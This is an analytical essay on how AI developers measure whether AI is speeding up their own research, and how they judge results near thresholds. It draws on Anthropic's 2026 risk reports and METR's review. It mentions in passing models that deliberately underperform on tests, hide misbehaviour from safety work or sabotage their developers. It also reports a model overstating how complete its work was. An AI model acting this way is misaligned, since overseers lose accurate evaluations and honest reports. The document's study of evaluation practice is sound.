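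Slow tests also lag behind new models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the biological risk from Claude Opus 4.6 partly with an uplift trial that the company ran on the older Claude Opus 4 and had not repeated. Relying on the old trial did little harm because Opus 4.6 already had the stronger safeguards, but it would matter more for a model near the next threshold.

Some harms have no other threshold. Anthropic's main worry about automated research is a lasting change in the global balance of power, which a biology test can't detect however fast research moves. Anthropic thinks this could put several times as much value at stake as any other risk it covers.

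A company can set two thresholds for the same harm without counting it twice, because a threshold determines when to act. Double counting becomes a problem when someone adds up the risks, for example to compare the total with a ceiling or with the benefits of continuing.

### Two ways to keep the books

Suppose a company estimates the chance of a catastrophe over the next two years. At the normal pace of AI progress, the risk is 2% from biology and 1% from cyberattacks. At the faster pace it expects, the risks are 3% and 1.5%. (These figures are invented.) The speed-up accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the combined risk.

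The company's biology and cyber teams enter the higher figures in its risk register, because those are their best estimates. Another team then adds a line for acceleration and enters 1.5 points there. The total is now 6%, a third too high:

| Line in the register | Counted twice | Sorted by harm | Sorted by cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Cyber | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Speed-up | 1.5% | No entry | 1.5% |
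| Total | 6% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Either of the last two columns is consistent. Sorting by harm suits the people who build safeguards, because the biology team has to protect against the full 3%. Sorting by cause helps in deciding how fast to go, because it shows that returning to the normal pace would remove 1.5 points. If the speed-up also creates a danger that has no line of its own, such as the change in the balance of power, the company can add that danger to either column.

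Anthropic's February report classifies harm by cause when it assesses sabotage, the risk that AI systems inside an organisation tamper with its work. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that from the catastrophe itself. This works only if the estimate for the catastrophe excludes sabotage. Anthropic avoids double counting by rating each risk in words, such as "very low", and never adding the ratings up.

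The benefits of precautions can overlap in the same way. In the example, safeguards that halve the biological risk save 1.5 points at the faster pace, and slowing down without the safeguards also saves 1.5 points. Doing both saves only 2.5 points, because the safeguards have less risk to remove once progress has slowed.

### Multiplying several measures of one speed-up

Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, algorithms then improve 1.32 times as fast, and overall progress is 1.16 times as fast. These three numbers describe one speed-up at different points in the same chain, and the last already includes the other two. Someone who finds them in three different documents might multiply them and conclude that AI has roughly tripled the pace of progress, well past Anthropic's threshold of 2, when the correct figure is 1.16.

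Multiplication makes sense for separate inputs, such as the computing power and algorithmic efficiency that make up effective compute, because a company can have more of one without more of the other. One way to check is to set the second factor to 1 and see whether the first still increases the total. Researcher productivity and overall progress fail this check. If AI didn't speed up overall progress, researchers could still be twice as productive, but progress would not have doubled.

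In Anthropic's February report, the median answer in a survey of 16 staff was that Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 100%. Anthropic's best estimate from model performance, in which it had low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. If both are right, staff had become twice as productive with little visible effect on the pace of progress, and a forecast of when other dangers will arrive should use only the estimate of pace.

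Overlapping measures also provide less evidence than they seem to. Staff who watch their AI agents merge eight times as much code will probably report a large gain when surveyed. The two results agree partly because one influences the other, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Crediting each new model with the whole gain

In Anthropic's biological uplift trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The gains over the internet-only group were 17 and 38 points. A register that listed each model separately and added the gains would show 55 points of uplift, but a person with both models would probably gain about 38, because they would use the better one.

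The same thing happens with a speed-up. If one model makes research 1.5 times as fast as a fixed baseline and its successor makes it 2 times as fast, the successor adds only the last 0.5. Adding both models' gains to the baseline would give a factor of 2.5, because the first 0.5 would be counted twice.

A threshold, however, should use the whole gain since a fixed baseline, because a moving baseline can hide a gradual speed-up. Google measures its misuse levels against a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether a release is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can already do.

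That second comparison is weak when two companies have equally dangerous models, because each can truthfully report that its own adds almost nothing to the danger from the other. Anthropic therefore gives two verdicts, one on the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose, and one on the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

### Do defences speed up too?

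A company that counts only the dangers that arrive sooner is measuring gross harm. AI may also speed up safety research and defences, so the net harm could be much smaller.

Suppose a dangerous capability is 36 months away at the normal pace and the safeguards against it will be ready in 48, because work on them has already begun. People are then unprotected for 12 months. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% for each unprotected year, the risk is 1%. Now let AI progress go twice as fast, so that the capability arrives after 18 months:

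| How much faster safeguard work goes | Safeguards ready | Time unprotected | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | Month 48 | 30 months | 2.5% |
| 1.5 times | Month 32 | 14 months | 1.2% |
| 2 times | Month 24 | 6 months | 0.5% |

The first row is the gross count. In this example, safeguard work has to go only 1.6 times as fast to keep the risk at 1%, and if it keeps up fully, the speed-up makes people safer because the unprotected period is shorter. This assumes the yearly risk stays the same, which it might not if attackers also use AI to work faster or if the public has had less time to get used to the technology.

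Chan and colleagues give reasons for expecting safety to lag behind capability. Safety is harder to measure, so AI may speed it up less. An AI system that hides its misbehaviour could also make safety seem to have improved when it hasn't. Governments and other institutions already take years to respond to a new technology, and if they hurry they may write rules that are too broad or that nobody can enforce.

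Anthropic adds that faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to learn from but not yet dangerous. This seems an especially strong reason, because AI can speed up the analysis of these models but can't extend the period before more dangerous ones replace them.

On the other side, Chan and colleagues suggest that AI might become good at forecasting attacks before it becomes good at helping with biological weapons, which would leave defenders better prepared at each level of danger. Companies can also monitor AI agents continuously, which they can't reasonably do with human staff, and agents leave detailed records of their work. Pachocki's warning about written reasoning suggests that this last advantage may be shrinking. Rapid progress might also push governments to act sooner.

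Anthropic argues that faster development might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It also argues that very advanced AI might then arrive while training methods still resemble today's, which it thinks are less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. Neither argument shows that defences keep pace, and both are convenient for a company that wants to build AI quickly.

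Defences will probably speed up more against hacking than against biological weapons, so a company needs a separate net estimate for each danger. Google draws a similar distinction when it recommends security levels. It counts on automated defence if someone steals a model that is good at hacking, but it doesn't count on such defence against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A company that has already lowered its cyber estimate to account for defences must not subtract them again when it estimates the effect of the speed-up.

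Until a company has measured how much AI speeds up its safety research, the gross figure is safer to use, as long as the company labels it as gross.

### When nobody counts the speed-up

Teams can just as easily leave out the risk that acceleration adds. In the two-year example, the biology and cyber teams might enter 2% and 1% because they assume the acceleration team is accounting for the faster pace. The acceleration team might enter nothing because the harms belong to biology and cyber. The register then shows 3% when the risk is 4.5%. This error is the same size as the one from counting twice, but more dangerous because it makes acceleration appear to add no risk.

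Anthropic's February report has gaps of this kind. It covers sabotage, automated research and two levels of chemical and biological weapons, but has no category for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report also leaves out cyber. If faster research brought dangerous hacking abilities sooner, that harm could only be counted under automated research. But Anthropic rated that risk very low in February, mainly because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating research. METR objected that this argument misses the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

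A second gap is that Anthropic's verdicts of low risk all leave out the risk from competitors it may speed up. Anthropic acknowledges that competitors can learn from its models, train their own on its models' answers without permission, or attract investment because Anthropic has shown that AI makes money. These competitors might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic discusses this in a separate chapter, as a caveat to the verdicts. Its verdict for a world in which every developer resembles Anthropic doesn't cover this risk either, because Anthropic assumes in that case that the others have its safeguards too.

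Stating the caveat is better than leaving it out, and the effect would be very hard to estimate. But if every developer treats its effect on the others as a caveat, nobody's total will include the speed-up of the whole industry.

### A risk or a source of risk?

Official documents differ on whether automated AI research is a risk in itself or makes other risks worse. Google's framework lists AI research as a risk domain alongside biology, cyber and manipulation, but also calls it a "cross-cutting risk factor". In April 2026, Google combined this domain with misalignment. Even Google's concern about theft is mostly about the abilities that the other domains cover.

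The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, treats automated AI research as a source of risk. Companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The ability to automate AI research appears in a separate list of model capabilities that may contribute to such risks. Companies must also look for risks beyond the four, which could include a sudden change in the balance of power.

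The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It doesn't give automated AI research its own category either, and discusses it mainly as a reason capabilities might advance faster than expected. Because the review doesn't set thresholds, this choice has fewer practical consequences than the EU's.

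A company that follows the EU's list has no separate entry for acceleration, so it can't count the speed-up twice as the example did. But the ability to speed up harms is then one of more than a dozen capabilities that might contribute to each risk, and the people assessing each risk could easily leave it to someone else. Google's approach makes that less likely because it treats acceleration as a domain with its own thresholds and tests. Harms are counted twice under this approach only if someone adds the harms in that domain to the same harms in the others.

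## How should a result close to the line be judged?

Suppose a company's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and its evaluators estimate an acceleration factor of 1.7. Treating the company as below the threshold when the true factor is above 2 would be a *false all-clear*, and treating it as above the threshold when the true factor is below 2 would be a *false alarm*. The evaluators can't rule out either mistake, so they need to know how likely each one is and how much harm it would do.

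### What more data can't fix

Part of the doubt comes from sampling noise. Surveying different staff, or building the index on different benchmarks, would have given a slightly different number. The *standard error* is the typical size of these chance differences, and evaluators can halve it by collecting four times as much data.

Systematic error pushes every result in the same direction, so more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. One common cause is weak elicitation, where evaluators fail to get a model's best work out of it. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists checking for this among good practices.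 Unrepresentative tasks, such as tidy coding problems that stand in for untidy research, usually make a model look more capable than it is.

Google has a reason to think weak elicitation matters less for AI research. Outsiders might work harder than Google to get dangerous help out of a model, but Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does. It therefore counts its own progress as evidence. That evidence has a different bias because it is an average over the recent past. If a company's pace rises steadily from 1.4 to 2 times the baseline over six months, the average is 1.7, even though the company has just reached the threshold of 2.

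More data can't settle what the threshold should be measured against. If AI was already helping during the baseline years, a 1.7-fold speedup over those years might be a 2.2-fold speedup over research without AI. Both figures can be correct, so someone has to choose which comparison to use, preferably before the result is known.

### The chance of being over

With a standard error of 0.3, an estimate of 1.7 is one standard error below the threshold of 2. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the evaluators have no other information, there is about a 16% chance that the true factor is above 2.

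Whether 16% is too high depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let p be the chance of being over the line, and let a false all-clear cost c times as much as a false alarm. Acting has an expected cost of 1 − p, and not acting has an expected cost of p × c. Acting is therefore better when p is greater than

1 / (1 + c)

If a false all-clear is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act whenever the chance that the true value is above the line exceeds 10%. It should therefore act here, even though its best estimate is below the line. With the same standard error, it should act on any estimate above about 1.6.

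Nobody has measured c. The Frontier Model Forum notes that missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running extra tests, which supports a value above 1 but no particular number. The value also depends on the action. An unnecessary round of testing does little harm, so a false all-clear might be 49 times as bad, and the company should run extra tests once the chance reaches 2%. An unnecessary halt does much more harm, so c might be only 3, and the company should halt once the chance reaches 25%. At 16%, this company should test more but not halt yet.

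The evaluators' prior expectations also matter. If they had good reason to expect a factor of about 1.3, give or take 0.3, combining that with the new estimate gives 1.5 and only a 1% chance of being over the threshold. If they had expected 2, with the same uncertainty, they would get 1.85 and a 24% chance. Two careful evaluators could therefore disagree about whether to act on the same measurement.

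Systematic error limits how much extra data can help. Without it, four times as much data would cut the 16% chance of being over the line to about 2%, if the estimate stayed at 1.7. If the evaluators think their method could also be biased by about 0.3 in either direction, the chance starts at 24%, and the extra data lowers it only to 19%. It would then be better to look for the bias than to survey more people.

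### Guard bands

Engineers face the same problem when a part measures just inside the permitted size. JCGM 106 (2012), a guide from eight organisations, explains how to decide whether something meets a requirement when the measurement is uncertain.

The simplest rule in the guide is to go by the measured value, but near the limit this is wrong about half the time. The alternative is a *guard band*, a gap between the limit and the measured value at which someone acts. In guarded acceptance, an item passes only if it measures inside the limit by at least that gap, and in guarded rejection, it fails only if it measures outside by at least that gap. The guide illustrates guarded rejection with speeding tickets. If the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard error of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should write tickets only from about 107 km/h.

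These rules give very different verdicts on the estimate of 1.7:

| Rule | Act on estimates above | Verdict on 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance, 95% sure of being below 2 | 1.5 | Act |
| A false all-clear costs nine times a false alarm | 1.6 | Act |
| Go by the estimate | 2.0 | Don't act |
| Guarded rejection, 95% sure of being above 2 | 2.5 | Don't act |

The top rule clears a company only if the upper bound on its acceleration factor is below 2. The bound is 1.64 standard errors above the estimate, so the estimate must be below about 1.5. By the earlier formula, the company treats a false all-clear as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

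JCGM 106 assumes that the quantity has essentially one true value and that someone has corrected for known systematic errors. AI progress satisfies neither condition, so its guard band needs to be wider than sampling noise alone would suggest. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a factor of about 2 with a range of 1.3 to 3, gives an idea of how wide. The top of that range is 1.5 times the estimate, and with uncertainty that large, a company would pass guarded acceptance only if its estimate was below about 1.3.

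A real drawback of such a test is that a company with a modest speed-up could fail it. But the rule also gives the company a reason to measure more precisely. If the company halved the standard error from 0.3 to 0.15, it would pass with any estimate up to about 1.75.

### How long a doubled pace takes to show

A capability index that normally rises 14 points a year rises 3.5 points in three months. At double the pace it would rise 7, so the evaluators are looking for a difference of 3.5 points.

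In Epoch AI's data, the record-setting models released between September 2024 and June 2026 typically lie about 1.2 points from a straight line fitted through them. After one month, a doubled pace would make a difference no larger than this scatter. After three months, the difference would be about three times as large. Even that would not be decisive, because a single unusually good model can land that far above the line, as Claude Mythos Preview did on Anthropic's index.

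Evaluators who see a model 3.5 points above the line must therefore wait to find out whether it was a one-time jump. Three months later, the best model would still be 3.5 points above the line if progress had returned to the old pace after a jump, but 7 points above if the pace had doubled. So the two predictions differ by 3.5 points only about six months after the pace would have changed. It may take longer to tell them apart for a single company, which releases fewer models than the whole industry. Each model's score is also uncertain by about three points either way.

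In practice, detection has been slower. Epoch AI found that the best models began improving nearly twice as fast around April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. Its *Data Insights* page dates the finding to 23 December 2025, about 20 months later. A company that checked after every release would probably have noticed sooner, but few people were looking for such a change at the time.

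It is also easier to tell that progress has sped up than to measure by how much. Judging a result against a threshold of 2 requires a precise growth rate, but Epoch AI couldn't give one because several of the curves it compared fitted each measure almost equally well.

### Testing after every release

A company that checks for acceleration after each release gets an earlier warning but risks more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one. Successive tests share much of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5%.

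The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten tests, each gets a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Given a scatter of 1.2 points, this raises the alarm level from 2 points above the trend to about 3.1. At a doubled pace, a typical model would reach the first level after about seven weeks and the second after eleven or twelve. The correction therefore reduces false alarms but delays the alarm by about a month, during which the company makes two months' worth of ordinary progress.

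How often a company releases models can also distort the result. Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can make progress look faster even if the underlying pace is the same, so it corrects for this by filling in daily values between releases.

Repeated analysis can also produce false all-clears. Suppose a company is exactly at the threshold and has a 5% chance of passing any one analysis. If it tries ten and publishes the most reassuring, its chance of passing could be as high as 40%. Even an honest company has to choose which analysis to use. Anthropic's two ways of bending its trend line in April 2026 gave ratios on opposite sides of 2.

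### Safety margins, and who may move them

A *safety margin* is a deliberate gap between the level that triggers action and the level thought to be dangerous. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed to design its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the dangerous level, measured in effective compute, and to repeat them each time effective compute grew fourfold. If danger begins at 600 units, the tests trigger at 100. A model at 99 passes, and the next test comes at 396, still below 600.

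The margin prevented overshooting but left little time. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the example in Anthropic's current policy, going from 396 to 600 takes just over two months, or just over one at double that pace. Nobody could build strong new safeguards that quickly, so the scheme depended on Anthropic's promise that once a test triggered, it would pause training until the safeguards were ready.

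Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. It wrote that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the size of the margin confidently, and acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish a sixfold gap. It had relied there on observation and rough predictions, which it thought posed minimal risk. Under the new policy, it would make informal estimates of how much further models might improve. This was more honest than giving an unsupported precise number, but outsiders could no longer check whether the margin was big enough.

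Google's alert thresholds are also a safety margin. When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level. If it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert. Since April 2026, Google has also had "tracked capability levels", which trigger lighter precautions for less severe risks. Anthropic's current policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with less demanding safeguards, but it doesn't define any.

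There is a good case for letting a company move its margin. Tests go out of date, and a model may set off an alert because the test was too easy. If the company had to respond fully every time, it would waste effort, and its staff would soon stop taking alerts seriously. Anthropic's first policy let the company replace a test that proved too cautious, but it had to update the policy, with the board's approval, before training continued.

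People look hardest for faults in a test when they dislike the result. A company that re-examines only its alerts can correct false alarms, but it can also dismiss real ones, and it will never discover a danger that its tests missed. Google at least allows itself to tighten alerts as well as relax them. It would be sensible to apply a relaxed alert only to the next model, so that the company can't use it to clear the model that just set it off. The company should also publish its reasons for the change.

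### Criteria fixed before the data arrive

Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights have tried a stricter approach for weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set out their criteria before collecting any data, to stop themselves from explaining away the results. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

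Researchers recruited 527 non-experts and asked them to plan attacks in invented scenarios. One group had only public tools, such as a search engine. Another had an AI model from the start. A third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

The model counted as giving material uplift in a field only if at least one score rose by 10% or more of its range and the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction. Both conditions had to hold for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. Amazon then trained the model against the weaknesses the study had found and updated its filters. When Amazon tested the model again, it no longer met these criteria.

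A second criterion was less useful, even though its threshold was fixed in advance. It was met if experts rated at least 10% of the AI-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction, and the model passed that mark in all four fields, with between 19% and 69%.

The rule for material uplift is also a form of guarded rejection, because the model passes unless the evidence shows that it helps. A smaller or noisier study is therefore more likely to clear the model. If a model's true effect on one score is exactly 10% of the range, each of the two comparisons has about an even chance of showing 10% or more. If their errors are independent, both do so only about a quarter of the time, so the model would pass on that score about three times in four, even before the significance test is applied. The rule partly makes up for this by using many scores, any of which can trigger the criterion. A more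 cautious version would clear a model only if the upper bound of its effect on every score was below 10%.

Much of this could carry over to acceleration. Before its next model is ready, a company could publish:

- the measure of progress and the baseline years;
- the kind of trend line, and where it may bend;
- the factor that counts as too fast, and the chance of error it will accept;
- how it will correct for repeated tests.

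This would have settled in advance which of Anthropic's two ratios counted. Requiring two comparisons to agree is less suitable. If a false all-clear is the worse mistake, a clear signal from either the capability index or the records of how staff work should be enough to trigger a closer look.

Other parts don't transfer. There is no control group of similar laboratories working without AI. Gupta and colleagues could set some of their pass marks from records of past plots, such as the share in which attackers used a weapon, whereas nobody has a record of past AI speed-ups and the harm that followed. Amazon could train its model to be less helpful with radiological weapons, but such training is no remedy for an ability that companies want.

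Fixed criteria can become outdated too. Gupta and colleagues expect to recalibrate theirs as models improve, and Anthropic abandoned prespecified tests in 2024 partly because its best tests changed so often. A company could replace an outdated benchmark without changing the rest of its rule, as long as it did so before seeing the new model's score.

### Who has to prove what?

With an estimate of 1.7 and a standard error of 0.3, nobody can show with 95% confidence whether the company is above or below the threshold. The same is true of any estimate between about 1.5 and 2.5, so in that range the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof.

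Developers' policies on close results differ and have changed. From October 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that its models were "sufficiently far" from its thresholds, which put the burden of proof on the company. Its current policy counts the AI-research threshold as met if the company determines that it is. This seems to leave the company below the line when the evidence is inconclusive, although the policy makes the determination easier by accepting a "plausible" link to automation. Google treats a model as acceptable if the company's assessment indicates that the model hasn't reached any of its capability levels.

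The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it holds most of the evidence. A company benefits from poor records and heavy redactions if critics have to prove that it has crossed the line, but from better records if it has to prove that it hasn't. The speeding ticket is also a poor analogy, because a ticket is a punishment and stronger safeguards are a precaution. Much of the harm from a false all-clear would fall on people outside the company.

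On the other hand, proving that a model lacks a capability gets harder as models improve. Anthropic had already found this with its old threshold for entry-level research work. If no company could ever prove that its model was below the threshold, the threshold would no longer distinguish a dangerous speed-up from an ordinary one. A careful company would also take on burdens that its competitors avoided, perhaps to guard against a danger that didn't exist.

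The burden of proof should depend on how disruptive each action is. A developer that can't show it is below the line should at least have to test more often, monitor its AI agents more closely and let outsiders see its data. A halt needs stronger evidence, though not proof. The company at 1.7 would take the less disruptive steps immediately and could use the extra data to try to show that it is below the line. It would pass if that data halved its total uncertainty, including any bias, and the estimate didn't move. If it still couldn't show that it was below the line by an agreed date, it would have to act as though it had crossed. Without such a date, a company could stay in the uncertain range indefinitely while its models kept improving.

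## How were the verdicts of 2026 reached?

In 2026, Anthropic measured a series of new models against its AI-research threshold and found each below it. But on 10 November, a day after releasing the latest one, it declared the threshold met. OpenAI and Google judged their models by their own rules, and neither reported reaching its highest level for AI research.

### Anthropic's case moves from a survey to two claims

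Anthropic's February verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The company also used its suites of AI research tasks and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, but kept most of that evidence private. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had already announced a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April.

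Anthropic also placed Mythos Preview below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The task suites had become too easy for the model, it was well above the company's trend line, and staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. Redwood Research thought a true fourfold gain was very unlikely. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2.

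The verdicts on Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September rested on the same two reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says, roughly, that the company does not see AI causing a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and that the model is not close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". Seniority matters because the substitution test covers the whole research staff.

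### How much of this is staff judgement?

The claim about substitution is almost entirely a staff judgement. Anthropic writes that the most significant factor was its experience using Mythos 5.1 for research and engineering before release. The model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, ignored important instructions and repeated actions that weren't working, and it sometimes destroyed its own work. Anthropic gives no specific examples, so readers can't tell how often these problems happened or how much they slowed anyone down.

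These are sensible things to look for, and people who use a model all day will notice faults that a benchmark misses. But many of these faults are problems of reliability, which better training might fix quite suddenly. Anthropic already finds them milder than in some earlier models. If they are fixed, the same staff might change their minds within one or two releases.

Anthropic's CoBench test bears on whether a model could substitute for its research staff. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the cause of a fault that Anthropic's engineers later resolved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and possibly much higher.

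In the August risk report, according to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. All are far below 85%, which supports the verdict. However, the 85% figure is a judgement, and finding the cause of a known fault is only a small part of research, so even a score of 90% would not show that a model could replace anyone.

CoBench results also conflict with other evidence about which models are better. Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points on CoBench but by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index, which is about a month's progress. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on CoBench, but staff found it somewhat more useful for similar work. Anthropic suggests that the lower score may be an artefact, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations. That may be true, and it didn't affect the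 verdict, but the explanation shows that Anthropic trusts its staff's judgement more than the CoBench score when the two conflict.

The claim about acceleration rests on more measurement. On the capability index, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, against 160.7 for Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the jump at Mythos Preview was a one-time event and that progress had since returned to its old rate. But the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, a width equal to more than nine months of progress at that rate. The scores are therefore compatible with both a return to the old rate and continued acceleration.

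Anthropic therefore also relied on its internal measures of research speed, most of which it redacted. It reported that these did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI, but warned that they lag and are poor at detecting very recent acceleration. In September, readers had only an inconclusive public measure and Anthropic's account of internal measures that they mostly could not check.

METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before release, with ten working days of access. It looked at scores on 212 benchmarks, sent Anthropic a questionnaire, interviewed an Anthropic researcher and ran a few tasks of its own. The model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at making a small language model train more efficiently. It was still below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments, which depend on taste and foresight. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully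 and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Anthropic's summary describes these findings as consistent with its verdict, which is fair on the question of substitution. But METR noted that it had not set out to check compliance with any threshold, and it did not estimate how fast the company was progressing.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR was already studying that question. Its team was at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October and had about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

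Anthropic could refuse individual data requests, but Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it learned about them from records and conversations.

Those records included the date on which each model became available to most employees, so METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. A model may spend months helping to build its successor before it launches, and outsiders who go by launch dates miss that period.

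METR's main analysis found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions, including about how task difficulty is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

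When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores may be the better guide. The baseline is another reason for caution, because Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025. Its policy compares the present with the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI helped much, and a higher baseline would lower the factor.

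METR's overall judgement also used the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Press coverage tended to omit these qualifications. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the company as developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

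METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. This is a believable way for AI to speed up research, but it doesn't show how much of the doubling came from the extra experiments.

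METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls from October, in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra points out that this is surprisingly close to the tenfold gain that a sustained doubling might require. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, a true 12-fold gain would make overall progress about 1.85 times as fast. If staff overestimated by the same proportion as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, the true gain would be about eightfold and overall progress about 1.65 times as fast. The polls therefore fit METR's estimate, but they would also fit a company whose progress was still clearly less than twice as fast.

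Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic's threshold also requires that the acceleration seem likely to grow if the trend continues. METR's findings therefore support every part of the acceleration test (the size of the speed-up, its cause and its direction), though with a lot of doubt about the size.

### The public and private versions

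According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right. Both phrases are true, but nobody can measure a company's pace precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public version would have imagined a factor much further below two.

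Anthropic treated the threshold as not met, which in effect put the burden of proof on showing that it had been crossed. The central estimate was just below the threshold, so the chance of being over it was perhaps somewhat under one half. A company that considered a false all-clear only twice as bad as a false alarm would act once that chance reached one third. METR thought that the models of 15 July might well have crossed the threshold.

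METR's review of the August report also came late. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it would have made more than seven months of ordinary progress between the date the report covers and the review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to ask for an outside review of the report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, is one of the two people who decide whether the company has reached the threshold. He responded to METR that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a better reason for secrecy than usual, because the danger being assessed is faster research.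 The public must still rely on METR's judgement, and METR wrote that it was itself relying on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

Cotra reports that in the first days of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 with a verdict that the model did not cross the threshold. The next day, the company declared that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models.

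*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts the system card's verdicts on biology and misalignment but rejects the one on AI research, under a heading that accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. Only days earlier, METR had estimated that research inside the company was going about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to 3 times. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic generally gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, though he thinks most of its decisions are good.

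Mowshowitz had raised the same complaint in August, when he predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. This matters because an advance commitment is useful only if the developer keeps it when it would rather not.

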